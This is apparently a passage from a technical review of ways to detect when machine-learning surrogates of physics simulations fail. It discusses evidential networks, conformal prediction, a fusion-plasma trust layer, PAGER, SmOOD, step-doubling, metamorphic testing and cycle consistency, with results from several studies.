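An evidential network estimates its uncertainty in a single pass. It outputs four parameters, γ, ν, α and β, of a distribution over the possible means and variances of the answer. The prediction is γ, and the uncertainty about it is β / [ν(α − 1)]. The parameter ν acts like a count of the examples that support the prediction, so a larger ν gives a narrower error bar. However, ν is not observed directly, so the network learns it through a loss function that penalises strong evidence for wrong answers. This gives the network no examples of what to output far from the training data.

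Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues tested evidential networks against four other methods in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Their surrogate replaces a costly simulation of individual molecules inside a larger fluid simulation. It has an autoencoder, which compresses the velocity field, and a recurrent network, which predicts the next compressed state. They trained it on fluid shedding vortices behind a cylinder and tested it on three kinds of unfamiliar data:

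- the same flow far from the training region, where the vortices have weakened;
- Couette flow, a steady flow between two plates in which velocity changes in a straight line from one plate to the other;
- random noise with values in the usual range.

The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each dataset from familiar flow. Where there are two values, the first is for the autoencoder alone and the second is for the complete surrogate.

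| Method | Distant region | Couette flow | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of six | 0.952, then 0.541 | 1.000, then 0.574 | 1.000, then 0.720 |
| Gaussian process | 0.998, then 1.000 | 1.000, then 1.000 | 1.000, then 1.000 |
| Evidential network | 0.615, then 0.988 | 0.718, then 0.964 | 0.783, then 0.999 |
| Dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |

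The Laplace approximation estimates how far a trained network's weights could move without spoiling the fit. Its score of 0.004 on Couette flow means that it almost always gave Couette flow lower uncertainty than familiar flow. This may be right, because Couette flow is simple and the surrogate may well predict it accurately. Ebert and colleagues label data by dataset, not by prediction error, so an easy flow that a detector correctly passes counts as a missed failure. They acknowledge that the Gaussian process may flag flows the surrogate handles well.

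Ebert and colleagues also gave the Gaussian process an advantage by searching for the kernel and length scale that best separated the familiar data from the unfamiliar test sets. A developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect couldn't do that, so the Gaussian process's near-perfect scores are probably optimistic.

The ensemble did badly in the complete surrogate because all its recurrent networks had been trained on the output of one autoencoder and then paired with others. Each autoencoder compresses the field differently, so the members disagreed even on familiar flow. Ebert and colleagues expect that training each pair together would fix much of this. Dropout did poorly at a rate of 0.1%, which they chose to protect accuracy. The passes barely differ at that rate. The rates in Chavare's network were around a hundred times higher.

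All these scores average the uncertainty over the whole field. If the error bars are ten times wider at 1% of the points and normal elsewhere, the average rises by only 9%, so such a detector could easily miss a small front that the surrogate has smoothed away.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets error bars from the surrogate's past errors and doesn't depend on how the surrogate works. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, a developer who wants 90% coverage does the following:

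1. Run the reference simulator on 99 inputs that played no part in training and resemble the queries to come.
2. Record the size of the surrogate's error on each one.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, q.
4. Report every new prediction as f(x) ± q.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. With n calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the rank to use is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 90% coverage, this requires at least nine cases.

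The guarantee holds on average across queries. If a developer calibrates the toy surrogate on random points between 0 and 1, its error bars are about ±0.2. This is wider than necessary for most queries, because the surrogate is exact over most of that range. The 10% of queries whose bars miss the true value are in the dip and the middle of the ramp, where a warning is most needed. At x = 0.25, the surrogate predicts 0.25 ± 0.2, but the true value is −0.75.

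The calibration runs would probably have revealed the dip, though, because there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 99 random points falls in it and shows an error of 1.0. Setting the bar at the 90th smallest error ignores the nine largest, so a developer should check where those nine errors occur before using the bar.

A developer can also calibrate separately for different ranges of the predicted value. On the toy curve, predictions between 0.2 and 0.3 would get an error bar of about ±1.0, because 40% of those queries lie in the dip. But only about ten of the 99 calibration points would fall in that range, which is barely enough to set the bar.

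Small calibration sets cause another problem. The 90% figure is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and the one actually drawn may give a bar with much lower coverage. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, use the fact that the true coverage C follows a Beta distribution,

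C ~ Beta(m, n − m + 1),

where m is the rank of the chosen error among n calibration errors. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, around 46% of developers would get a bar that covers less than 90% of new cases, and around 10% would get one that covers less than 86%.

Their solution is to choose a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then find the lowest rank that satisfies both. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage with 100 cases, a developer would use the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. On the toy curve, this widens the error bar from about ±0.2 to ±0.45, but the wider bar still misses the dip. With fewer than 29 cases, no rank is high enough, because even the largest of 28 errors gives less than 90% coverage about 5.2% of the time. Verrinder and Markham's laser simulator can complete 29 runs in about ten minutes, but a single full-vehicle crash simulation can take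 thousands of processor-hours.

Both guarantees fail if new cases don't resemble the calibration cases. The ReLU surrogate for y = x² is almost exact between 0 and 1, so a developer who calibrates it there gets a very narrow error bar. At x = 2 it returns about 3 with the same narrow bar, although the true value is 4.

### A trust layer for fusion surrogates

Vakhshouri tested what happens to conformal error bars when conditions change. His trust layer gives any surrogate of plasma stability conformal error bars, alarms for unfamiliar inputs, and recalibration with a few simulations of a new design. He wrote down his hypotheses and pass criteria before running the main tests. He works at the company dataquanta and supplies the analysis code on request.

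The larger test used a public dataset of 38,879 simulated plasmas resembling those in the JET tokamak, with growth rates calculated by the physics code MISHKA. On held-out plasmas from the same source, error bars of ±0.016 covered 89.9% of the true values, against a target of 90%. When he trained and calibrated the surrogate on less strongly D-shaped plasmas and tested it on more strongly D-shaped ones, coverage fell to 85.3%. He had predicted a larger fall and attributes the difference to how similar the plasmas in this dataset are.

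One standard remedy is to give more weight to calibration errors from cases that resemble the new ones. On a milder shift, where the old and new shapes overlapped, this reweighting raised coverage from 89.0% to 91.1%. On the full shift it returned infinitely wide bars for 99.7% of cases, because the calibration data contained nothing comparable. Vakhshouri considers this the correct answer, and the infinite bars do at least show the user that the calibration is no help.

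Simulating a few of the new plasmas worked better. With 30 of them as calibration cases, average coverage returned to 90.3% with bars of ±0.026. Coverage depended on which 30 were used, and in the worst 5% of 200 draws it was about 82%. The Beta formula predicts about 81%. Using 100 cases made the bars only slightly narrower. Alternatively, a user can send the cases flagged by either the ensemble's spread or the Mahalanobis distance to the physics code. The two alarms together flagged 22.7% of the new shapes, and the bars covered 92.5% of the rest.

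Average coverage also hid a weakness on strongly unstable plasmas, those with growth rates above 0.2. Error bars of a single width covered only 78.4% of these, compared with 95% of plasmas near the edge of stability. Calibrating separately for each range of predicted growth rate raised coverage of the strongly unstable plasmas to 88.4%.

#### Results with a second physics code

Vakhshouri also trained surrogates on 50 runs of BOUT++, a slower code that includes electrical resistance. The runs simulated a single plasma with different values of resistivity and viscosity. The surrogates' error bars covered 92.3% of the true growth rates in 42 later runs, but these runs tested only interpolation because their values lay between those in the training set.

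He then tried a wider test with 127 BOUT++ results for 96 plasmas, holding out whole plasmas at a time. He also checked the labels and excluded runs whose growth rates came from a numerical artefact at the inner boundary of the simulation. His first quality rule was too strict and rejected 46 of 64 runs for the planned SPARC tokamak. After he corrected it, the same simulations yielded 51 usable SPARC labels instead of 14.

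A surrogate made of decision trees had an average error of 0.087 on unseen SPARC plasmas, compared with 0.200 for guessing the median every time. Its error bars covered 90.4% of all held-out labels and 86.4% of the SPARC ones, but they were typically ±0.20, as large as the average error of the median guess.

#### When spread stopped predicting error

In an earlier conference abstract, Vakhshouri reported a rank correlation of 0.69 between the ensemble's spread and its error. He later found that he had scored the ensemble before one member finished training. With every member fully trained, the correlation on familiar inputs was about zero. As in Chavare's crash study, one badly trained network had apparently made the spread look more informative than it was. Because the errors on familiar inputs are nearly uniform, he now uses a fixed-width conformal error bar for them and uses the spread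 only to flag OOD inputs.

The alarm has caught some cases that simpler checks miss. The tokamak DIII-D passed a range check on all 15 summary inputs, such as plasma current and shape, but the ensemble's spread was 0.053, above the threshold of 0.030. The cause was the pressure profile, which falls more steeply away from the centre than any in the training data. In the BOUT++ tests, the alarm flagged all three tokamaks absent from training and none of the three plasmas included in it, but six cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

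#### Faults in the inputs

Several of the surrogate's errors turned out to come from how Vakhshouri had prepared its inputs.

| Fault | Effect | Fix and result |
|---|---|---|
| Resistivity and viscosity entered as values around 0.000001–0.0001, beside inputs near 1 | The prediction stuck at 0.33 for every case with a growth rate above 0.25, even in training | Taking logarithms cut the error from 0.053 to 0.028 |
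| Pressure and magnetic profiles entered without rescaling | Larger errors | Rescaling cut one network's error by 18% |
| Profiles sampled at evenly spaced points | Only one or two points fell in the steep edge region, which raised a simple network's error by 16% | Packing points near the edge recovered the loss |
| Training and use followed different rules for building the inputs | Probably contributed to the large error on JET | One shared routine, so far only in the MISHKA surrogates |
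| Rescaling divided by a spread close to zero | A small real difference became about 100 standard deviations, and the ensemble's members diverged | A minimum value for the divisor |

A version of the surrogate with unscaled profiles and evenly spaced points still had 90.2% coverage on familiar plasmas, because conformal prediction widens the error bars to fit the model's errors. The width of the bars hinted at these faults, at ±0.037 compared with ±0.016 for a much simpler network on the same data. A developer can make this comparison for any surrogate by calibrating a basic model alongside it.

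### Combining uncertainty with a second score

A surrogate's error bars can be narrow even where its predictions are wrong. *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a curve that follows y = x² except between 2.25 and 3.01, where it drops by 20. With one choice of training points, uncertainty was low between about 2.2 and 2.7 although the predictions were far off. PAGER adds a second score that tests whether the query is consistent with known training outputs.

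Both scores rely on a training method called anchoring. In place of the query x, the network receives a training example r, called the anchor, and the difference x − r. It learns to give the same answer whichever anchor it gets. At prediction time, the developer runs the query with several anchors and uses the spread of the answers as the uncertainty.

For the second score, the developer swaps the roles. The query becomes the anchor, and the network has to predict the outputs of training examples, which are already known. The score is the largest error over, for example, 100 training examples:

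score(x) = maxᵣ |yᵣ − F([x, r − x])|.

A large score means that the network can't reconcile the query with its training data. PAGER then groups the queries in a batch by both scores. Queries with low uncertainty and a low or moderate second score count as familiar, and those with high values of both count as high risk.

Thiagarajan and colleagues measured missed failures as the share of cases rated familiar or low-risk that were among the worst fifth by true error. On the curve with the drop, combining the scores reduced this share only from 6.0% to 5.6%, or to 4.8% with a slower version of the second score. On a rapidly oscillating curve, combining them reduced it much more, from 11.8% to 2.4%. They also tested nine regression problems with 2 to 32,000 inputs, leaving a gap in the range of training outputs. PAGER missed fewer failures than both rival detectors on eight of them. On the ninth,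 a standard test function with many local minima, one rival did better, at 9.3% against PAGER's 10.9%.

PAGER's categories are relative, which limits its use as an alarm. In these tests, "high uncertainty" meant the top quarter of the batch, so a batch in which every prediction was accurate would still have a quarter in that group. A user who needs an absolute alarm would have to fix the cut-offs in advance, for instance from familiar cases. The faster version took 1.55 seconds for 1,000 queries on one graphics card, compared with 40.9 seconds for the slower one.

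Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where researchers developed PAGER, has begun using it in a project on large physics simulations. A surrogate will replace part of the calculation at each time step, and the simulation will call the physics code whenever PAGER detects a failure. The project's developers control how the surrogate is trained, so they can include the anchoring that PAGER needs. A developer with an existing network can keep most of its weights and train only a new final section with anchoring. On an image task, this worked about as well as anchoring the whole network. It still requires access to the network's internals and training data, so a user who can only query a finished surrogate cannot add PAGER to it.

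## What can be learned by querying the surrogate alone?

A user who can only query a finished surrogate can still test it with inputs whose outputs should be related in a known way. For example, if the real system is symmetric from left to right, mirroring the input must mirror the output. The user can query the surrogate with an input and its mirror image, then mirror the second output back and compare it with the first. If they differ by d, at least one is wrong by d/2 or more, though the comparison doesn't show which. Even if they match exactly, both can be wrong in the same way.

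The tests in this section need little access to the surrogate, but each needs something else.

| Test | What the user compares | Extra queries | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Outputs before and after small changes to the input | Dozens to hundreds | True answers for past cases, to learn which sensitivities accompany errors |
| Step-doubling | One prediction over time T and two chained predictions over T/2 | Two | A surrogate trained for several lengths of time step |
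| Metamorphic relation | Outputs for an input and for a transformed copy | One per relation | A rule, such as a symmetry, that the real system obeys |
| Cycle consistency | The input and an estimate of it recovered from the prediction | None | A second model that maps outputs back to inputs |

### Nudging the input

Ben Braiek and colleagues built the SmOOD detector in 2022 for Bombardier's surrogates. They assumed that the simulator's equations describe behaviour that is smooth, or at least smooth in pieces, so a good surrogate should also respond smoothly. An unusual reaction to a small change in the input then suggests that the prediction is unreliable. They also cite earlier experiments by Novak and colleagues, in which a network's slopes depended strongly on how close the input was to the training data.

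Let f be the surrogate, x a design described by 15 numbers, and Δ a random nudge that changes each number by at most δ. SmOOD computes four statistics over many nudges:

- SA, the average of |f(x + Δ) − f(x)|;
- SV, the variance of |f(x + Δ) − f(x)|;
- JA, the size of the average of J(x + Δ);
- JV, the size of the variance of J(x + Δ).

J is the Jacobian, here the list of the output's slopes with respect to each of the 15 inputs. Its size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. SmOOD averages over nearby points because the surrogate is a ReLU network, whose slope changes abruptly where two of its linear pieces meet.

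SA and SV need only queries. JA and JV need gradients, which a black-box user doesn't have but can estimate by changing one input at a time slightly and dividing the change in output by the change in input. With 15 inputs, this takes 16 queries per point, or 800 for 50 nudged points. Bombardier's networks process 1,960 designs in under 16 milliseconds, so they could answer these queries almost instantly. The method would be impractical for a surrogate whose input is a field with thousands of values, because each point would need thousands of queries.

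The statistics alone do not say which values are suspicious. SmOOD learns that from past errors:

1. Train the surrogate and measure its errors on validation designs.
2. Label a design as bad if its error exceeds the upper end of the 99% confidence interval for the validation error. For time-to-climb, this was 8.65% of the output range.
3. Compute the four statistics for every validation design.
4. Train a classifier to separate bad designs from good ones using those four numbers. Bad designs are rare, so the developer first adds synthetic ones that resemble them.
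5. For each new design, compute the statistics and flag it if the classifier's risk score, which runs from 0 to 1, is above 0.5.

Steps 1 and 2 need true answers, so SmOOD is not a query-only method. Ben Braiek and colleagues found that between 1.4% and 5% of validation designs were bad. At those rates, collecting 30 bad examples would take roughly 600 to 2,100 runs of the reference simulator.

SmOOD was tested on time-to-climb and two other quantities that matter in early aircraft design. Maximum take-off weight is the most the aircraft can weigh at take-off within its structural limits. Balanced field length is the shortest runway on which the aircraft can either take off or stop if an engine fails. Each quantity had 2,259 designs for training and validation and 1,960 for testing. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

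| Quantity | Bad predictions among 1,960 | Share caught | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum take-off weight | About 23 | 91% | 72% |
| Time-to-climb | About 103 | 93% | 70% |
| Balanced field length | About 22 | 73% | 76% |

The three catch rates average about 85%, but the detector caught about 90% of all bad predictions because most of them concerned time-to-climb. The 73% for balanced field length is based on so few cases that one more or one fewer catch would change it by almost five percentage points. There were few false alarms, about 41 for time-to-climb and fewer than ten for each of the other two.

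Bombardier's Gaussian process gave much poorer warning of its own errors. Its standard deviations were no larger on bad predictions than on good ones, and their median was lower on the bad ones. A rule of thumb that compared each prediction with the known outputs of neighbouring designs caught only about a tenth of the bad predictions of take-off weight and balanced field length. The Gaussian process made more bad predictions, and different ones, so the comparison isn't like for like.

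Both sets of designs came from the same sampling plan, so these results concern errors inside the sampled range. Ben Braiek and colleagues describe the bad designs as rare corner cases, not a new distribution. The study therefore provides little evidence about behavioural drift.

### When a wrong answer is smooth

SmOOD relies on how the surrogate reacts to small input changes, so a surrogate that is wrong but reacts normally can pass. The toy curve shows this when a user changes x by up to 0.02 in either direction.

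| Query x | SA | JA (average slope) | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.54 | 0.11 | 11 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.30 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.0 |

A slope check with a threshold of 5 flags x = 0.54, on the ramp that bridges the jump. It also flags x = 0.50, where the prediction is exact, because half the nudged inputs land on the ramp. It misses the dip at x = 0.25 and the jump beyond the data at x = 1.3, where the surrogate has the same slope as at x = 0.80.

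No classifier using only these four statistics could do better. They are identical at 0.25 and 0.80, so any rule based on them that flags the wrong answer also flags the right one.

Drift can be just as hard to detect this way. The ReLU surrogate for y = x² has a slope of about 2 at x = 10, the same as at the edge of its training range. The random forest and the Gaussian process have slopes of about 0 there, the same as the true curve at x = 0. Each slope is ordinary for its surrogate, although the errors are between 81 and 100.

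This probably explains why SmOOD did well on time-to-climb, the quantity with the most abrupt behaviour. A fitted network has to rise or fall steeply between similar designs with very different climb times, and that steepness reveals the error. By the same reasoning, SmOOD should do poorly where the training designs missed the abrupt change.

A surrogate that averages over possible outcomes is harder to detect because it is less steep than the true function. SmOOD's classifier could in principle learn that low sensitivity accompanies errors, provided the validation data include such errors. A user without labelled errors has to guess whether high or low sensitivity indicates error, and would naturally guess high, which is wrong for this kind of surrogate.

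A surrogate's predictions can be less sensitive to input perturbations where they are less accurate. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) tested a detector that perturbs the input at random and measures how much the predictions disagree. On a gas flow with shocks, which are abrupt changes in pressure and density, its AUROC was 0.12, 0.09 and 0.38 for predictions 16, 32 and 64 time steps ahead. An AUROC of 0.09 means that the bad prediction reacted less to the perturbation in 91% of pairs of one bad and one good prediction. One would expect this if the surrogate's worst errors were shocks it had smoothed away, but Lakshmanan and Chopra did not test the cause.

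Reversing the alarm so that it fires on insensitive predictions would not solve the problem. It would score 0.91 on the worst of those three cases but only about 0.4 on another of their systems, a spreading chemical reaction, where high sensitivity was a weak sign of error. Without some true answers, a user cannot tell whether high or low sensitivity indicates error in their own system.

### Comparing one long step with two short ones

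Many surrogates predict how a system changes over time, and for these there is a comparison with a known outcome. Simulating a flow for ten seconds must give the same result as simulating it for five seconds and then for another five. Lakshmanan and Chopra use this to score a surrogate f(s, T), which takes the present state s and returns the state after time T:

score(s, T) = ‖f(s, T) − f(f(s, T/2), T/2)‖.

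The first term is a single prediction over the whole interval. The second is made in two half-steps, with the surrogate's own prediction for the halfway point used as the input to the next. For a field, computing the difference in each grid cell gives a map of where the two predictions disagree.

A decaying quantity that starts at 100 illustrates what the score measures. Its true value after time T is 100·exp(−T), which is 36.8 at T = 1. Each of the three surrogates below is wrong in a different way.

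| Surrogate's rule | One step of 1 | Two steps of 0.5 | Score | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decays in a straight line: s(1 − T) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 36.8 |
| Decays at half the true rate: s·exp(−T/2) | 60.7 | 60.7 | 0 | 23.9 |
| Never changes: s | 100 | 100 | 0 | 63.2 |

The score detects the straight-line rule because that rule is internally inconsistent. It misses the other two rules, which are perfectly consistent but describe the wrong system. A high score is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a low score shows only that the surrogate is internally consistent.

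Lakshmanan and Chopra observed the case in the last row. They trained two networks only to make the single and chained predictions agree, without using the simulator's outputs. The disagreement fell about a millionfold within 20 passes through the data, but the error against the simulator did not improve because the networks had learned to return their input unchanged. Adding this score to the training loss can therefore make it a weaker detector. In their main method, they train on the simulator's outputs and compute the score only afterwards.

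#### What the score guarantees

Suppose the surrogate's error is at most ε for both step lengths, and the true system magnifies a difference between two states by at most a factor L over time T/2. Then:

1. the single prediction is within ε of the truth;
2. the halfway prediction is within ε of the true halfway state;
3. the true system turns that halfway error into at most Lε by the end;
4. the second short step adds at most another ε.

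The two predictions can therefore differ by at most ε + Lε + ε, so

score(s, T) ≤ ε(2 + L).

If ε is 0.01 and L is 3, the score cannot exceed 0.05, so a higher score means that at least one of the assumptions is false. A low score does not imply that the error is small.

The bound also doesn't limit the score at a shock or a collision. An arbitrarily small difference in state can decide whether a ball has hit the wall yet, so no finite L exists and even a very accurate surrogate may get a high score. Lakshmanan and Chopra regard this as helpful because surrogates tend to fail at sharp events. But the bound only allows high scores there, and experiments are needed to show whether they occur and whether they accompany errors.

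#### A blurred front

There is reason to expect high scores where a surrogate has smoothed a front by averaging. Suppose cells behind a front contain 1 and cells ahead of it contain 0, and in time T the front advances by 0, 2 or 4 cells with equal probability, depending on a speed that the surrogate's input doesn't include. In half that time it advances by 0, 1 or 2 cells. A surrogate that minimises squared error returns the average outcome. The table shows the four cells ahead of the starting front, assuming the surrogate treats a blurred front as a mixture of sharp ones.

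| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of T | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two steps of T/2 | 8/9 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Difference | 2/9 | 0 | 0 | 2/9 |

The two predictions disagree because the single step uses one unknown speed throughout, while the chained steps in effect draw a new speed halfway. They disagree only at the front. A sensitivity check would not flag a ramp that is gentler than the true jump.

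The score in this example depends only on the surrogate and its input, which omits the true speed. If that speed rose to 20 cells, far outside the training range, the error would grow but the score would stay the same. Every test in this section has this limit, because comparing the surrogate's own outputs cannot reveal a change in something its input leaves out.

#### Results on three systems

Lakshmanan and Chopra trained one surrogate for each of three systems. The Oregonator models an oscillating chemical reaction whose fronts spread across a surface, Euler 2D is the gas flow with shocks, and Ball 3D is a ball bouncing inside a box. The Oregonator and Euler surrogates are convolutional networks with 3.56 million weights, and the ball surrogate is a smaller network without a grid.

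The evaluation covered predictions at six step lengths, from 2 to 64 base time steps. At each length, the test runs were either like those in training or had mildly or strongly shifted physical conditions. A prediction counted as bad if its error was in the worst quarter for its combination of test settings. The AUROC was above 0.5 in 53 of the 54 combinations, with a median of 0.76. Each combination has only 80 to 100 predictions, so each AUROC is based on 20 to 25 bad ones.

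They then trained every surrogate three more times from different random seeds. The average AUROC over all 18 combinations for each system shows how much the first result depended on the particular network.

| System | Average AUROC, main run | Average AUROC, three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Oregonator | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Euler 2D | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Ball 3D | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The overall median barely changed, at about 0.75, and 53 of the 54 combinations again scored above 0.5. But the near-perfect results on shocks appeared only in the main run. The Euler figures differ between the two sets of results, although the paper describes the sets as agreeing, so 0.78 is a safer estimate of what a new user would get.

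The same caution applies to the comparison with other detectors, which covers familiar runs at the three longest steps. In the main run, step-doubling had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for an extra network output trained to predict the error and 0.77 for an ensemble of three networks. With the three-seed figures, step-doubling's average falls to 0.77, which matches the ensemble, but step-doubling requires training one network instead of three.

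On the shock flows, a cruder score, the steepness of the predicted field, did better, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.96. Its AUROC was at or below 0.53 on the Oregonator, and it has no meaning for a ball. When a surrogate preserves some trace of a shock, that trace shows where to distrust the prediction.

Numerical analysts have long estimated a solver's error by halving its time step, a technique called Richardson extrapolation. Lakshmanan and Chopra tried this on the gas-flow simulator itself. For predictions of four steps or more, the resulting estimates ranked the surrogate's errors no better than chance. The technique measures where the simulator is inaccurate, and the surrogate may be inaccurate in different places. It also took 61 minutes for the six step lengths, whereas step-doubling took under a second for each.

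#### Where step-doubling fails

The only combination below chance was the bouncing ball under strongly shifted gravity and bounciness, with an AUROC of 0.44 at 16 time steps. With three seeds, the AUROC was 0.59 at 16 steps and fell below chance at 32 steps instead, to 0.43. Lakshmanan and Chopra attribute the failure to miscounted wall collisions, which build up into a large position error.

Part of the reason is probably that the network receives the ball's position, velocity and spin, but not the strength of gravity or how much speed a bounce preserves. When these change, both the single and the chained predictions still follow the old physics, so they can agree and still be wrong, as with the surrogate that decays at half the true rate.

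The network also needs to be trained for several step lengths. A network trained only to predict 64 steps ahead can't be expected to be accurate at 32, so its chained prediction is meaningless and the score measures noise. When Lakshmanan and Chopra trained networks on the 64-step length alone, even the 64-step predictions got worse, with 1.7 times the squared error on the gas flow and six times on the ball. They did not report an AUROC for these networks, so their claim that the score breaks down rests on the argument above.

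A user therefore has to find out which step lengths the developer used. The half-step comparison is impossible if the surrogate has one fixed time step or, like Verrinder and Markham's laser model, has no time variable.

The user also needs a threshold for the score. Lakshmanan and Chopra set it from the scores on held-out runs, which requires no true answers but does require runs that resemble those in use. They average the map of disagreements into one score per run, which can hide a small faulty front, as averaging error bars does. The map is more informative because, in their examples, it shows high disagreement along the reaction fronts and the boundaries between gases, close to where the true errors lie.

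### Testing known symmetries

Software testers faced a similar problem with programs whose outputs they could not check for correctness. Metamorphic testing, which dates from the 1990s, instead checks whether two outputs are related as they should be. For example, if every road runs both ways, a program that finds the shortest route from A to B should find a route of the same length from B to A.

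Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, apply this to MeshGraphNets, a network that predicts how a fluid moves on an irregular mesh of points. Their main example is flow past a cylinder. The mirror test works as follows:

1. reflect the mesh and the flow from top to bottom, reversing the sign of the velocity across the channel;
2. run the surrogate on the reflected case;
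3. reflect its prediction back;
4. measure the difference from the prediction for the original case.

A second test renumbers the mesh points, which changes nothing physical, and checks that the predictions stay the same. A third checks whether the predicted flow creates or destroys fluid. Li and colleagues measure this against the reference data, so a user with only query access could not run the third test in this form.

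#### Does the relation really hold?

A failed test indicates an error in the surrogate only if the real system obeys the relation being tested. In the cylinder data, the cylinder sits 7.2 millimetres off-centre and the mesh points have no exact mirror partners, so even a perfect surrogate would fail an exact mirror test. Li and colleagues therefore compared the mismatch in the mirror test with the error caused by matching each point to its nearest reflected neighbour alone. The mismatch was typically four times as large as this error and was larger in all 180 cases, which covered six trained networks and three flows.

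To remove the remaining doubt, Li and colleagues built a perfectly symmetric channel without a cylinder, where the mirror relation is exact. The networks failed all 18 tests. In the first, the difference between the two predictions was 1.1 times the size of the prediction itself, although the same network's typical one-step error on ordinary flows was only about 2%. Li and colleagues point out that these figures measure different things, but the gap shows that a network can predict familiar flows accurately without preserving the symmetry.

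A test that fails on every query is of little use for deciding whether to trust a particular prediction. It cannot rank queries by reliability, and the error may lie entirely in the prediction for the reflected case, which was not in the network's training data. The failures are still a reason not to use the network on mirrored geometries.

The networks passed the renumbering test exactly, because MeshGraphNets treats the mesh as an unordered set of connected points. A pass confirms that the software handles the mesh properly, but does not measure the accuracy of the predicted flow.

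Choosing relations takes knowledge of the system. For air flowing round a wing, Li and colleagues rejected the mirror test because the wing meets the air at an angle, and the constant-density version of the fluid test because the density varies by a factor of about two. When they had three language models propose relations for the cylinder flow, a panel of other models accepted only 4 of 25 without reservation. Most of the rest failed one of the conditions or lacked evidence for it.

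#### What the tests missed

Li and colleagues then inserted ten faults into the software around the surrogate and checked which ones the three tests detected. They ran 30 trials per fault, using six networks with five random renumberings each.

| Inserted fault | Detected in 30 trials |
|---|---|
| Inflow set to zero | 30 |
| Fluid given a velocity at the walls | 30 |
| Output left in the network's rescaled units | 30 |
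| The two velocity components swapped | 30 |
| Mesh connections shuffled | 20 |
| Some mesh connections removed | 0 |
| Output doubled | 0 |
| Sign reversed in the time-stepping | 0 |
| Time step doubled | 0 |
| Velocity across the channel set to zero | 0 |

The fluid-conservation test detected the first three faults, and the mirror test detected the swapped and shuffled ones. Many other checks would also find the gross faults that these tests detected every time. Li and colleagues inserted all the faults, so the detection rate isn't an estimate of how many real defects the tests would find.

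The tests systematically miss faults that multiply every output by the same factor. They compare f(Mx) with M f(x), where M denotes mirroring, and such a fault scales both sides equally, so their relative difference stays the same. Li and colleagues tried factors from 1.1 to 4, and the tests detected none of them in any of the six networks. The networks predict the change in velocity over one time step, which the software adds to the current velocity. A surrogate that predicted changes four times as large as the original's would have raised no more alarms.

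A metamorphic test misses any fault that obeys the relation being tested. When Li and colleagues set the velocity across the channel to zero at 99% of the points, the renumbering test caught the fault in all six networks, because which points were affected depended on their numbers. When they set it to zero at every point, no test caught it, because a field of zeros is unchanged by renumbering and is its own mirror image.

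Symmetry tests can miss erroneous smoothness caused by averaging. The average of a set of mirrored outcomes is the mirror image of their average, so a surrogate that blurs every front in a symmetric system still passes a mirror test. The same is true of tests that shift or rotate the whole system. These tests can show that a surrogate has learned a symmetry badly, but not whether it has lost sharp features.

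Li and colleagues tested a different architecture, training six Fourier neural operators on two simple equations for a repeating domain, where shifting the input must shift the output by the same amount. The networks passed all 24 shift tests but failed all 24 tests of whether the total was conserved. Checking several kinds of relation is therefore more useful than running many tests of one kind, and each relation needs only one extra query per prediction. Li and colleagues run these tests before deployment to map where a surrogate breaks known rules, not as alarms on individual queries.

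### Passing the prediction through an inverse model

An earlier consistency test checks whether the input can be recovered from the prediction. *Improved Surrogates in Inertial Confinement Fusion with Manifold and Cycle Consistencies* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2019) describes a surrogate, F, for experiments in which lasers compress a capsule of fusion fuel. From five settings, F predicts four X-ray images and 15 quantities such as the energy yield. A second network, G, estimates the settings from these outputs. If both networks work, G(F(x)) should be close to x, a property called cycle consistency.

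To test it, they varied one setting over 100 values while keeping the other four fixed, used the inverse network G to recover the settings from each prediction, and computed R² between the recovered and true values. An ordinary surrogate had an R² of 0.999 on the 15 output quantities, but the R² of the recovered values was negative for two of the five settings, which is worse than always guessing the average. This happened with three different inverse networks. Adding cycle consistency to the training raised those R² values to between 0.53 and 0.70.

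A cycle can fail because of the inverse model, since different settings may produce nearly the same outputs, in which case no model can recover the settings. Here the same inverse networks gave better results with the retrained surrogate, so at least some of the error came from the original surrogate. But the retraining included a version of this test, so the improved score is weaker evidence that the retrained surrogate is accurate than the earlier failure was that the original had a fault.

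The training also made the surrogate's predictions change less when Anirudh and colleagues added noise to the settings. They consider this a benefit because they expect a response to vary gradually where there are few samples. But they also describe the physics as having sharp, nonlinear features, and if a surrogate trained to vary gradually misses one of these, a sensitivity test is less likely to detect the error.

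Averages can hide local errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Topological Data Analysis and Visualization for Evaluating Data-Driven Models*, mapped the errors of a related fusion surrogate over 8 million held-out simulations. They found the errors concentrated around two separate peaks in the space of settings, although the usual averages had looked normal. They also define the cycle error for each input separately, as a user would need for an alarm.

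Someone with query access alone would have to train an inverse model. True outputs to train it on are as scarce as they are for any other check. The surrogate's own outputs are easy to obtain, but an inverse trained on them would invert the surrogate instead of the real system, so it would recover the right settings even from wrong predictions.

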